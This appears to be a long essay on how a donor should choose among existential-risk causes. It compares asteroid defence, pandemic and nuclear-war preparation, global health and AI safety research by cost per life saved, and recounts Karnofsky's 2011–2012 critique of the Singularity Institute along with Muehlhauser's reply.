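The engineer faces a similar choice between giving to one project and giving to several. Suppose $120,000 would save 12 expected lives at one institute and 10 at another. Splitting the money equally would save 11, one fewer than giving it all to the first institute, but would make it less likely that all her money is wasted. The world gains little from this extra safety, because other donors already support many different projects.

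Small donors usually do the most good in expectation by giving everything to their best option. Large donors have more reason to spread their money, because each additional dollar to any one institute does less good as their gifts grow. The option ranked first on a long list of rough estimates is likely to be overrated, so the real gap between the first and second choices is probably smaller than it looks. Small donors who spread their donations would then lose less expected good, but they still wouldn't do more good than by giving everything to their first choice.

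Donors who support projects that will probably fail have another reason to diversify or to give through a fund. If each project has a 4% chance of a major success, a donor who funds five has an 82% chance of seeing no major success, while one who funds fifty has a 13% chance. But if funding more projects means making smaller grants, and smaller grants are less likely to succeed, the donor may lose more than she gains.

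Caution makes more sense for money that donors have not yet given away. If many donors hold shares in the same AI company, a fall in the share price would reduce all their donations at once, when the remaining money would be most useful. Selling some shares protects the projects these donors support, but the donors will have less to give if the price keeps rising.

### Research that makes things worse

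A donation can do harm, not just fail to help, because research can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. To design a vaccine, for example, a laboratory might study how a virus could become deadlier, and its results might help someone make the deadlier version.

Clancy (2024) examines this danger for science as a whole in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*. He imagines a philanthropist whose grants speed up scientific progress, making people healthier and richer sooner. Terrorists may also learn to engineer deadly viruses sooner, perhaps before anyone has developed good defences. In his preferred model, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

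If there is no risk of civilisation collapsing, the benefits of faster science outweigh the harms unless the new dangers kill more than about 0.15% of the population each year, or about 12 million people today. Clancy compares this with forecasts from a tournament of 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters", people with good records at predicting near-term events. The median specialist gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4%. Both groups' forecasts imply far fewer deaths than 0.15% of the population a year.

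The possibility of extinction can change whether speeding up science does more good than harm. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, the specialists' figures imply that speeding up science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more for this to be true on the superforecasters' figures. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but a donor who cares greatly about future generations has more reason than most to worry about being wrong.

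The engineer wants to fund research on safety rather than science in general, so the balance should be better. But safety research is hard to separate from other science. Clancy quotes von Neumann's 1955 warning that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" in technology. Karnofsky similarly worried that the Singularity Institute's approach might itself be dangerous.

Suppose the $1 billion of research has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 1 in 100,000, a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount, and a 10% chance of doing nothing. The expected reduction is then only 30% of what it would be if the research were certain to help. With a constant risk of 20% per century, the cost per life saved rises from $2,000 to about $6,700, which is more than GiveWell's charities need to save a life. If the chances of helping and harming are 50% and 40%, the cost rises to $20,000.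 A longer future doesn't solve this problem, because it increases the possible harm as much as the possible benefit, and it makes the donation worse if harm is more likely than help.

Nobody has good enough evidence to tell 60% from 50% here. Philosophers call the inability to tell whether an action's long-run effects will be good or bad "cluelessness". Beckstead and Thomas discuss a simple kind, in which buying cake instead of ice cream might conceivably have enormous consequences. Since there is no reason to expect either choice to turn out better, it seems reasonable to treat the possibilities as cancelling out.

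The engineer's case is harder, because she has specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects and no reliable way to weigh them. A published method might help defenders more than attackers, or the reverse. If she cannot assign even rough probabilities, she cannot use expected value to choose between funding the research and funding malaria nets. Malaria nets have the same problem to some extent, since the people they save will affect economic growth and technological development. Faster growth might bring dangerous inventions sooner, but it might also shorten the dangerous period, as in Aschenbrenner's model.

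The engineer can at least choose work that would be hard to misuse. Wastewater monitoring and better protective masks would hardly help someone planning an attack, but instructions for making a virus more contagious might be exactly what they needed. If two projects seem about equally useful, she should fund the one with fewer ways to cause harm. She can often tell which one that is without knowing how long humanity will survive.

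## Asteroid defence and other fields as comparisons

Premise 5 is that research on the chosen risk is a better use of donations than work in other fields. Asteroid defence is a useful comparison because astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their paths, while nobody can do anything similar for a hostile AI or an engineered virus.

### A rule for comparing fields

People in effective altruism usually compare fields by scale, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours uses a version by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which the three multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

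good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar).

The three fractions on the right are, in order, scale, tractability and neglectedness. The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel out, which leaves good done per dollar.

Suppose that solving 1% of a problem would save 1,000 lives, and that a 1% increase in resources would solve 0.1% of it. If the field receives $10 million a year, a 1% increase costs $100,000 and saves 100 lives, at $1,000 each. If the field receives $1 billion a year, a 1% increase costs $10 million and saves the same 100 lives, at $100,000 each.

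Because the intermediate terms cancel, the rule contains no more information than a direct estimate of good per dollar. It helps only if the three parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Budgets are usually easy to find, but tractability is much harder to estimate, and people with no evidence about it often assume that a field responds to money roughly as other fields do.

Assuming that extra money does more good in a neglected field can make a hopeless field look excellent. Hardly anyone pays for research on perpetual-motion machines, so a few thousand dollars might double the field's funding, but no amount of money would produce a working machine. A real field may be small because earlier funders examined it and found nothing worth paying for. A donor therefore needs to know why others stay away. Neglect is less worrying when the people who would benefit have little money or political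 power, or when the danger is so rare that no politician expects to face it.

The rule also works badly when a project needs a large sum before it can produce any results. A partly built telescope can't find asteroids, so a 1% increase in its budget may achieve nothing until someone provides the rest.

### How astronomers measure the risk

Craters and telescope observations show how often asteroids of each size hit the Earth. The Moon has no weather to erase its craters, and geologists dated parts of its surface using rocks that Apollo astronauts brought back. Dividing the number of craters of a given size by the age of the surface gives an average rate of impacts. Telescopes show how many asteroids cross the Earth's path and therefore how often one should hit.

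Small asteroids are far more common than large ones. In 2013, one about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and the shock wave injured more than a thousand people. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) gives objects between 1 and 10 kilometres wide about a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting Earth in an average century, or one impact every 500,000 years. For objects wider than 10 kilometres, the chance is about 1 in 1.5 million per century, or one impact every 150 million years. An object of roughly that size hit Mexico 66 million years ago and wiped out about three-quarters of all species, including every dinosaur except the birds.

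Astronomers find asteroids by photographing the same patch of sky several times and looking for objects that move relative to the stars. After a few nights of measurements, they can fit an orbit to an asteroid's positions, and with more observations they can usually project its path for a century or so.

Astronomers can also estimate how many asteroids they have missed. If 19 out of every 20 large asteroids a survey sees are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. The true figure may be a little lower, since the missing asteroids are likely to be the hardest to see.

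Systematic surveys began in the 1990s. They have now tracked over 95% of near-Earth asteroids wider than 1 kilometre and, very probably, all those wider than 10 kilometres. None of the large asteroids they found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century, so the estimated risk fell sharply:

| Width of object | Chance of impact in an average century | Chance in the next century, given the surveys | Share of the estimated risk removed |
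|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 km | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 96% |
| Over 10 km | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 150 million | 99% |

The remaining risk partly reflects doubt about the models of how many asteroids exist. Newberry notes that if the best of those models are right, the surveys have already found every asteroid wider than 1 kilometre.

The asteroid surveys were worth paying for because they might have found an asteroid on a collision course early enough for people to do something about it. A search that finds nothing dangerous saves nobody, because the asteroids would have missed the Earth anyway. A fair estimate of the surveys' value therefore has to use the risk as people understood it before the search began.

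### From a probability to a cost per life

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, made one of the first such estimates. He considered a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids. He assumed that it would halve a 1 in a million chance that an asteroid would cause human extinction this century. If humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years with a population of 10 billion, 1.6 × 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake. The system then saves

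0.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 1.6 × 10¹⁶ = 8 billion years of life,

at $2.50 each.

The assumption that the system would halve the risk was a guess, and others have since relied on it. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* combines it with a cost of $250 million a year, which comes from a 2010 report on asteroid surveys.

Newberry updated Matheny's estimate using what governments had already spent instead of a hypothetical budget. He put the cost of the surveys at about $600 million and left out the cost of deflection. He made two estimates because scientists agree that a 1-kilometre asteroid would be a catastrophe but disagree about whether even a very large one would kill everybody.

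His first estimate assumes that no impact would cause extinction, and it counts only objects between 1 and 10 kilometres wide. The calculation has four steps:

1. Before the surveys, the chance of such an impact within a century was 1 in 5,000.
2. Newberry assumes a 1 in 20 chance that early warning would avert the damage, by deflecting the asteroid or by helping people survive. The chance that the surveys prevent a disaster is therefore 1/5,000 × 1/20, or 1 in 100,000.
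3. NASA estimated in 1992 that such an impact could kill a quarter of the world's population, or about 1.9 billion people. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving them is worth 19,000 expected lives.
4. Dividing $600 million by 19,000 gives about $31,600 per life.

His second estimate covers objects wider than 10 kilometres and gives each a 1% chance of causing extinction if it hits. If humanity never leaves the Earth, he expects about 10¹⁴ future lives, so an impact destroys 10¹² of them on average. With a 1 in 1.5 million chance of impact and the same 1 in 20 chance that warning helps, the surveys save about 33,000 expected lives at $18,000 each. With the same surveys and asteroids but a guess that people spread through the Solar System, he expects 10²⁷ future lives, and each dollar saves more than 500 million of them.

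Two careful estimates of the value of asteroid defence differ by a factor of about 72, even though asteroid impact is the best-measured existential risk. Newberry's figure is $18,000 per life, while Matheny's works out to $250 if a life lasts a century. Matheny's system cost 33 times as much as the surveys in Newberry's estimate, but he assumed a risk of extinction 150 times higher, a chance of averting it ten times higher, and a future 1.6 times as large.

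The 1 in 20 chance is the weakest number in Newberry's calculation. He calls it a placeholder and notes that nobody has ever averted an impact. The surveys cost $158,000 per life saved if the true chance was 1 in 100, and $3,160 if it was 1 in 2, which is less than GiveWell's top charities need to save a life.

The evidence about deflection is better now. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. An asteroid 1 kilometre wide has more than 200 times the volume, so the same impact would barely change its speed. But a survey might give decades of warning, and over that time even a tiny change in speed can turn a hit into a miss. Newberry's 1 in 20 therefore looks pessimistic for an asteroid that astronomers find early, and the past surveys may have been nearly as good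 a use of money as malaria nets.

Further spending on asteroid detection would save far fewer lives per dollar. Newberry supposes that $1.2 billion would find every remaining asteroid wider than 1 kilometre. At a risk of 1 in 120,000, those asteroids account for about 16,000 expected deaths over the next century, so he estimates a cost of $75,000 per life. But this assumes that detecting an asteroid always makes it harmless. If warning has the same 1 in 20 chance of helping, the cost rises to about $1.5 million per life.

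He also puts the cost of removing the remaining extinction risk at just under $1,800 per life. This estimate assumes that a very large impact, which has a 1 in 150 million chance of happening, would certainly cause extinction. If such an impact has only a 1% chance of ending humanity, as he assumed for the past surveys, and warning helps only 1 time in 20, the cost rises to $3.6 million per life, even counting 10¹⁴ future lives.

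Finishing the search is still a reasonable use of taxes, since $1.5 million is well below the $14.2 million at which the US Department of Transportation values a life. But a donor could save about 270 to 430 lives by giving the same amount to charities GiveWell recommends.

### Who pays for asteroid defence

NASA's main project in this field is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. In reflected sunlight, a large dark asteroid can look like a small bright one, or not show up at all. An asteroid warmed by the Sun gives off heat whatever its colour, and astronomers can work out its size from the amount of heat. NEO Surveyor will operate about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth in the direction of the Sun, and will search areas of sky that telescopes on the ground cannot observe because of the Sun's glare.

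The telescope's main targets are asteroids at least 140 metres wide. Around 25,000 of these are near the Earth, and astronomers have found fewer than half of them, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. One of them could devastate a region but not end civilisation, so most of what the telescope finds will have little to do with existential risk.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in July 2026 that the mission would cost $1.595 billion over its lifetime. NASA plans to launch it in September 2027 and has committed to launching by June 2028. The project is within its budget, but GAO warned that it has little money in reserve and has had trouble with its detectors and a new test chamber.

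Congress gave NEO Surveyor $300 million for the 2026 financial year, more than the $266.3 million the White House had requested (Kiraly, 2026, *You just saved NASA's budget*). For 2027, the House Appropriations Committee recommended $283.7 million (Villafranca, 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*), but that figure is not yet law. In mid-November Congress was still funding the government through a stopgap measure due to expire on 11 December, and, according to The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026), the final decision would probably fall to the new Congress in 2027.

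The NEO Surveyor telescope has broad support. According to *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026), the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46% in 2027 but kept money for the telescope. A $120,000 donation would fund less than four hours of the mission at its 2026 budget, and Congress could reduce its own contribution by the same amount.

In 2012 the B612 Foundation, an asteroid-defence charity, announced a plan to raise about $450 million from private donors for its own infrared telescope. It raised only a small part of the money and later dropped the project. Taxpayers are now funding a telescope with much the same purpose.

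Donors might achieve more through lobbying. The Planetary Society campaigned in 2025 against cuts to NASA science, and supporters sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages. Kiraly, who runs the society's government relations, credits the campaign with saving NASA's budget. But the White House had not proposed cancelling NEO Surveyor, so the campaign probably mattered more to other missions.

In 2015 the astronomer Martin Rees told the Guardian that reducing asteroid risk was worth $1 billion a year, calculated like an insurance premium. Boslough (2019) reconstructs the assumptions behind this rough figure, which are that an impact every few million years kills a billion people, each life is worth several million dollars, and recovery costs ten years of world output at $100 trillion a year. With one impact every 4 million years and lives worth $3 million each, the expected loss is ($3,000 trillion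 + $1,000 trillion) / 4 million, or $1 billion a year.

Rees's premium, however, is worth paying in full only for complete protection, and it is based on the average rate of impacts over millions of years. If surveys have removed 96% of the risk for the next century, the premium falls to about $40 million a year. NASA already spends several times that on NEO Surveyor alone. Smaller asteroids, most of which astronomers have yet to find, justify the rest of the spending.

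For years the world spent more on asteroid defence than on research into the risk from AI, and people who worried about AI complained about it. NASA's budget for planetary defence grew about fortyfold in the decade to 2019. The complaint now seems out of date, because funding for AI safety has grown so quickly that it appears to exceed the $300 million for NEO Surveyor, especially if one includes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. An exact comparison would also have to count ground-based telescopes and other countries' programmes on the asteroid side.

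The complaint that asteroid defence received more money than AI safety was never a strong argument. It shows that AI safety was more neglected, but the extra money for asteroids bought telescopes that engineers already knew how to build. In 2012, AI safety had no such obvious use for more money, as Muehlhauser's doubts about finding the right mathematicians show.

### Larger risks with no record

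Most people who study existential risk think AI and engineered pathogens are far more dangerous than asteroids. Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 1 in a million from asteroids and comets and 1 in 10 from AI, which is 100,000 times higher.

Some of these numbers are much better supported than others. In 1992, NASA estimated the risk from asteroids 1 to 10 kilometres wide at about 1 in 5,000 per century, and Ord's estimate for an average century, made nearly three decades later, is about the same. Forecasters disagree far more about engineered pathogens, with a 140-fold gap between Clancy's specialists and superforecasters.

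Humanity's long survival suggests that the natural risk of extinction is low. Our species has existed for roughly 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping it out in each century, it would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting this long. This evidence is limited because nobody would be here to notice if the species had died out, but fossils of other species also suggest that natural extinction is slow. None of this evidence applies to dangers from new technology. Genetic engineering has existed for only a few decades, and machines that surpass humans at everything have never existed.

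A donor can still compare the two fields without knowing the risk from AI precisely. On Newberry's assumptions, the past surveys lowered the chance of extinction by 1/1.5 million × 1/100 × 1/20, or 1 in 3 billion, for $600 million. That is 1 in 1.8 billion per $1 billion. If the risk from AI is only 0.1% this century, a hundredth of Ord's estimate, $1 billion of research would match the surveys by removing 1 part in 1.8 million of that risk. It would need to remove even less to match the next $1 billion spent on asteroids, because most large asteroids are already catalogued.

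This is a very low standard, and a serious research field that did any good at all would almost certainly meet it. But if the engineer thinks the research is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, even a tiny but certain benefit from finding asteroids is better.

Asteroid defence has risks too. Carl Sagan pointed out that a country able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Newberry says little about deflection, partly because he worries about spreading dangerous information. Looking for asteroids has few such risks, which is one advantage it has over research on AI or viruses.

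The comparison therefore supports only part of premise 5. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction has good reason to fund research on AI or pathogens rather than asteroids, since the remaining asteroid risk is tiny and governments are paying to reduce it. But asteroid defence is an easy alternative to beat, so the comparison doesn't show that the research is a better use of money than malaria nets, or even that it reduces the risk from AI or pathogens.

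### Very large comets

One objection is that asteroids are only part of the danger from space, yet almost all the searching so far has been for them. A comet may come from the outer Solar System on an orbit that takes thousands of years, and astronomers cannot see it until it is on its way in. According to Universe Today, comets move faster than asteroids and often arrive with very little warning.

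Comet Hale–Bopp had a nucleus perhaps 60 kilometres across, several times the width of the object that killed the dinosaurs. It passed the Sun in 1997, less than two years after its discovery. It came nowhere near the Earth, but if it had been on a collision course, nobody would have had time to design, build and launch a spacecraft to deflect it. Since surveys have found nearly all the asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, comets may now account for most of the remaining risk from objects that size.

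Very large comets are neglected, partly because there is little anyone can do about them. They therefore show how the rule for comparing fields can mislead. Newberry thinks the chance that a comet causes a catastrophe in the next century is about 1 in 120,000, much the same as for the remaining asteroids, but that comets would cost far more to track.

If a comet would also kill 1.9 billion people, the risk amounts to 16,000 expected deaths over the century. To match even the GiveWell top charity with the highest cost per life saved, a programme would have to remove all of that risk for less than $87 million, which is under a third of what Congress gave NEO Surveyor for 2026. A telescope alone could not remove the risk, because detecting a comet does not stop it.

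Counting future generations would strengthen the case for comet defence, but also the case for research on AI and pathogens. A donor who still wants to protect people from comets could fund preparations for feeding them if dust from an impact blocks the sunlight. The same preparations would help after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, both of which are more likely than a comet impact.

### Pandemics, nuclear war and global health

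Pandemics fall between asteroids and AI in how much evidence there is about the risk. History shows how often natural diseases spread around the world, but no engineered disease has threatened to kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which contains the estimate that Thorstad corrected, gives a cost of between 12.5 cents and $1,600 per year of life across its three models of the risk. It puts the cost of preventing a biological attack that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people at $250,000 to $2.5 million per year of life.

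The highest chance of extinction in the first model is 12,500 times the lowest in the second, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie at least show that uncertainty as a range. The weakest input is the assumption that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1%, for which they give no range. If the true cut is a tenth as large, every cost estimate should be ten times higher.

The low costs per life also depend on counting future generations. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the first model gives between $156,000 and $6.25 million per life. The second gives at least $39 million, more than American regulators would pay. These figures leave out the benefit of protection against ordinary pandemics, which Shulman and Thornley thought was enough to justify their pandemic measures. Asteroid defence has a smaller benefit of this kind, from warnings about asteroids that could destroy a city. Much AI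 safety research may have none, unless it also makes today's systems more reliable.

Nuclear war has only a short historical record. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the chance of such a war had been 3% every year, the world would still have had about a 1 in 10 chance of getting through those 77 years without one. The record therefore rules out a very high risk, but it is too short to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

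Estimating how much a donation would reduce that risk is even harder. Governments spend huge sums on nuclear weapons, while private donors spend very little on preventing their use. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest such donors, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. A donor could see this as an opportunity, since the next dollar may go further now that there is less money, or as a warning, since an outside evaluation had cast doubt on whether the foundation could reach its main goal.

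In a nuclear war, bombs that explode high above the atmosphere could destroy electrical equipment across a continent, and most industry would stop without power. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* compares preparing for such a collapse with research on AI safety. Both of its models give high confidence that the next dollar does more good when spent on preparation.

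But the models give very different estimates of how much good that is. Being ready a year earlier raises the long-term value of humanity's future by an average of 0.07% in the first model and 0.00017% in the second, about 400 times less. The weakest input seems to be how far a temporary collapse would damage the distant future. In the first model, losing a tenth of the world's industry matters about as much as losing all of it, because smaller disasters are more likely. In the second, preparing for the smaller disaster is about 30 times less cost-effective.

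The two models agree about AI safety, but this is limited evidence because each relies on an assumption about how much good AI safety research does, which nobody has measured. If both assumptions are too low, the models will agree on a wrong result.

Global health has the best evidence of these fields, because researchers have tested its main programmes in randomised trials. GiveWell's figure of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved is still an estimate, and its weakest input is probably how well old trials predict what the programmes achieve now. Early trials of vitamin A supplements found that they prevented about a quarter of deaths among young children. A later trial with about a million children in India found a reduction of only 4%, which could have been due to chance. Children's diets and medical care have also changed since the early trials, and mosquitoes in many places have become resistant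 to the insecticide on older bed nets.

These doubts might change GiveWell's figure several times over. The doubts about the other fields are much larger, as the costs for people alive today show:

| Use of the money | Cost per expected life, present people only | Least certain input |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's top charities | $3,500–$5,500 | Whether old trials still apply |
| The engineer's imaginary $1 billion of research | $12,500 | Whether the research lowers the risk at all |
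| Past asteroid surveys | $31,600 | Whether a warning would have helped |
| Preventing extinction from pathogens, first model | $156,000–$6.25 million | What $250 billion would achieve |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | $1.5 million | Whether a warning would help |

The hypothetical research ranks second only because it is assumed to cut risk by 1 in 100,000. If it cut risk by 1 in 1 million, it would cost $125,000 per life saved, four times as much as the past asteroid surveys. Nobody has evidence that could show which figure is more accurate.

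## Whether concern about a threat justifies funding a particular researcher

Premise 6 is that the chosen recipient can do the research. Suppose the engineer becomes convinced that advanced AI could kill everyone, and then meets a mathematician who has worked on the problem for years on a small salary. It is tempting to reason that the threat is grave, he is working on it, and so she should fund him. That conclusion needs at least five more claims:

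1. The problem yields to research now. It may be too early to make a machine safe if nobody knows how anyone will build it.
2. His plan addresses the problem. He might solve his equations and find that AI developers have no use for them.
3. He can carry out the plan.
4. Nobody else would do more good with the money.
5. His work does not add to the danger.

If the five claims are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has an 80% chance, this rises to about 33%, so a donor who feels fairly sure of every claim should still expect at least one to be false.

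The multiplication gives only a rough estimate. The true figure is higher because a capable mathematician is more likely than a poor one to choose a workable plan. The failures also differ in how much they matter. If somebody else would have used the money slightly better, the engineer's donation does only slightly less good than it could have, but if the work adds to the danger, her donation does harm.

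A 3% chance of success may still be worth paying for when the stakes are enormous. The engineer might therefore think that the stakes justify funding the mathematician, whatever her doubts about him.

### Why high stakes do not identify a recipient

Let V be the value of preventing extinction. Let p₁ and p₂ be the amounts by which $120,000 would lower the chance of extinction if she gave it to the mathematician or to a rival institute. She should choose the mathematician when

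V × p₁ > V × p₂.

The number of lives at stake does not change how two donations compare, because it multiplies the benefit of both. Suppose a donor's money would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in a billion if she gave it to a mathematician and by 3 in a billion if she gave it to an institute. Counting only people alive today, giving to the mathematician would save 8 expected lives and giving to the institute would save 24. With Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, the numbers are 10 million and 30 million, so the institute is still three times as good.

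Higher stakes increase the loss from choosing badly from 16 lives to 20 million, so they are a reason to spend more time comparing recipients. They strengthen the case for funding the mathematician only when the engineer compares him with something that has little effect on extinction, such as malaria nets.

In a 2010 discussion below GiveWell's post on the Singularity Summit, Karnofsky complained that most arguments for existential-risk charities would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the staff. The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied that people can set a minimum for a probability they cannot estimate. For example, someone might give the copper market at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing very well in 30 years without knowing the exact odds.

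This is a good reply to people who refuse to put any number on a threat. But a minimum estimate of the risk from AI does not give us a minimum estimate of how much a particular charity reduces that risk. Karnofsky said he could not comfortably put the Singularity Institute's chance of success above any threshold.

Around 2011 a blogger asked well-known scientists and writers how they would give $100,000 to charity. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan said he would spend a week or two looking for a research project in tropical medicine that could benefit significantly from the money. If he found none, he would give it to Médecins Sans Frontières, which he already supported and trusted to spend it well. He did not believe that AI threatened humanity's existence, and he thought $100,000 would hardly affect the timing or size of AI's benefits.

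Egan did not doubt that tropical diseases kill people, but he still wanted to check the project before paying for it. John Baez and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter also named Médecins Sans Frontières. The blogger was frustrated that most respondents accepted the arguments about AI and then ignored them. But a person can believe without contradiction that AI is dangerous and that no charity on offer would make it much safer. Few respondents let the blogger publish their answers, so the exercise is weak evidence of what experts thought.

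### The Singularity Institute in 2011

The best-documented dispute about a recipient concerns the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, they originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this was completely wrong, and the institute turned to safety around 2003, so anyone who funded it before then paid for work he came to think was dangerous.

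In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed members of the institute's staff. The institute spent about $500,000 a year and had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned $80,000, the institute's president Michael Vassar $60,000, its chief operating officer about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. A programme for visiting fellows cost about $15,000 a month.

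Some of the work was on theory, such as how a machine could rewrite its own code while keeping the same goal. Staff were also writing papers to win academic respect, and Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that the institute's people were good at interpreting evidence.

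Karnofsky asked the institute's staff whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more work. They said they had no immediate plans for the extra money, although a team to build safe AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. The institute had no definite use for the engineer's $120,000, which would have been almost a quarter of its budget.

Karnofsky still accepted that the threat was real but doubted that this team had the right approach. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders could recognise, such as patents, publications or a commercial product in speech recognition or translation. The staff feared that publishing general insights would help other people build dangerous AI. Their fear was reasonable, but it left donors with little evidence to judge the research by.

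The staff also pointed to their supporters, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. His search tested the case for the threat, much of which Karnofsky already accepted, more than the institute's ability to address it.

Tallinn and Karnofsky discussed this in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn hoped for research on devices such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that such tools were hard to value because nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his concern.

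### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky set out his case at length in May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. By then he understood the institute's plan as developing a theory of "Friendliness", which would ensure that a very powerful AI had goals compatible with what people want. The institute might then build such an AI itself or give the theory to others.

He thought an AI built on this theory would still be extremely dangerous, and he put the chance of a disaster at over 90% even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory. Cryptographers have had decades of practice, yet they often prove that a system is secure and later discover a mistake in the proof or in their definition of "secure". The institute proposed to rely on a far more ambitious theory without being able to test it first.

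Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a "tool". A tool finds the best option and shows it to the user, who decides whether to follow it, as a driver does with a route from Google Maps. He called a program that carries out its own choice an "agent". He expected that programmers could build very advanced AI as a tool, which could then help them solve the remaining safety problems. Because the institute seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent, he feared it was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

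He also objected that the plan required too many things to happen for the theory to matter. He thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. Some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

Together, his two figures imply less than a 1% chance that the theory would be relevant and that an AI built on it would also be safe. This alone does not rule out a donation, because a 1% chance of preventing extinction would be a bargain at $500,000 a year. His stronger objection was that any effect the institute's work did have would increase the risk, though he expected it to have none.

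Karnofsky thought donors had to rely heavily on the quality of the institute's people, because it was not repeating something that had worked before. He found few impressive endorsements or achievements, and no clear targets for measuring progress. Staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, though they had achieved little that showed it. They spent a lot of time on essays and rationality training and little on the theory that was supposedly their purpose. In 2009 the institute also lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of its budget for the year.

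He concluded that withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than donating, partly because it would give the staff a reason to improve.

### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser had joined the institute's staff in September 2011 and become its head two months later. He agreed with much of the criticism of the organisation and posted a list of recent changes below Karnofsky's essay. Before he arrived, the institute had no strategic plan or working donor database, and had ignored its accountant's recommendations. It now had both, published monthly progress reports, and had three or four people checking its bank accounts. Muehlhauser expected it to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He claimed only that it was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

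A colleague suggested that these improvements would have been impossible without more money. Muehlhauser disagreed, because many of them had cost very little and came from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He also admitted that, as an intern in April 2011, he had shared the institute's fear of AI but felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he had seen how the institute was run, though by 2012 he was happy to ask for money.

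Muehlhauser was less willing to give ground on the plan. *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* draws on an answer by Yudkowsky, who argued that tools have hidden dangers, so the people who build them would also need specialists who can foresee what a mathematical design would do in the real world. Muehlhauser added that someone will want an agent because agents are powerful, and that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent.

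Muehlhauser also denied that the case for the institute depended on a long chain of predictions. He reduced it to four steps: machines will eventually do most tasks, they will not necessarily do what we like, research can improve the odds, and the research should start now. This is a good argument for funding someone to study the risk from AI. But it applies equally to any competent group, so he still had to explain why donors should choose his.

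He explained this by comparing the Singularity Institute with the Future of Humanity Institute, the only other organisation working so directly on the problem. The Future of Humanity Institute published more and benefited from Oxford's reputation, but the Singularity Institute could hire people with unusual backgrounds and try things a university would not, such as attracting young mathematicians with a Harry Potter story about rationality. He thought reforming the Singularity Institute would be easier than starting a new organisation, because it already had donors, supporters and experience.

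Karnofsky replied that a broad mission made the institute harder to trust. Donors can check whether a group delivers a particular theory it promised, but if it promises to do whatever lowers the risk from AI, they have to rely on its judgement, so its people need an exceptional record. He also wanted to compare the institute with every other charity a donor could fund. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he was still asking whether MIRI's technical problems were likely to prove useful.

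### Open Philanthropy's grants

Three years later Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which reviewed MIRI far more thoroughly. MIRI submitted five recent results in mathematics and computer science. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and staff member Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research.

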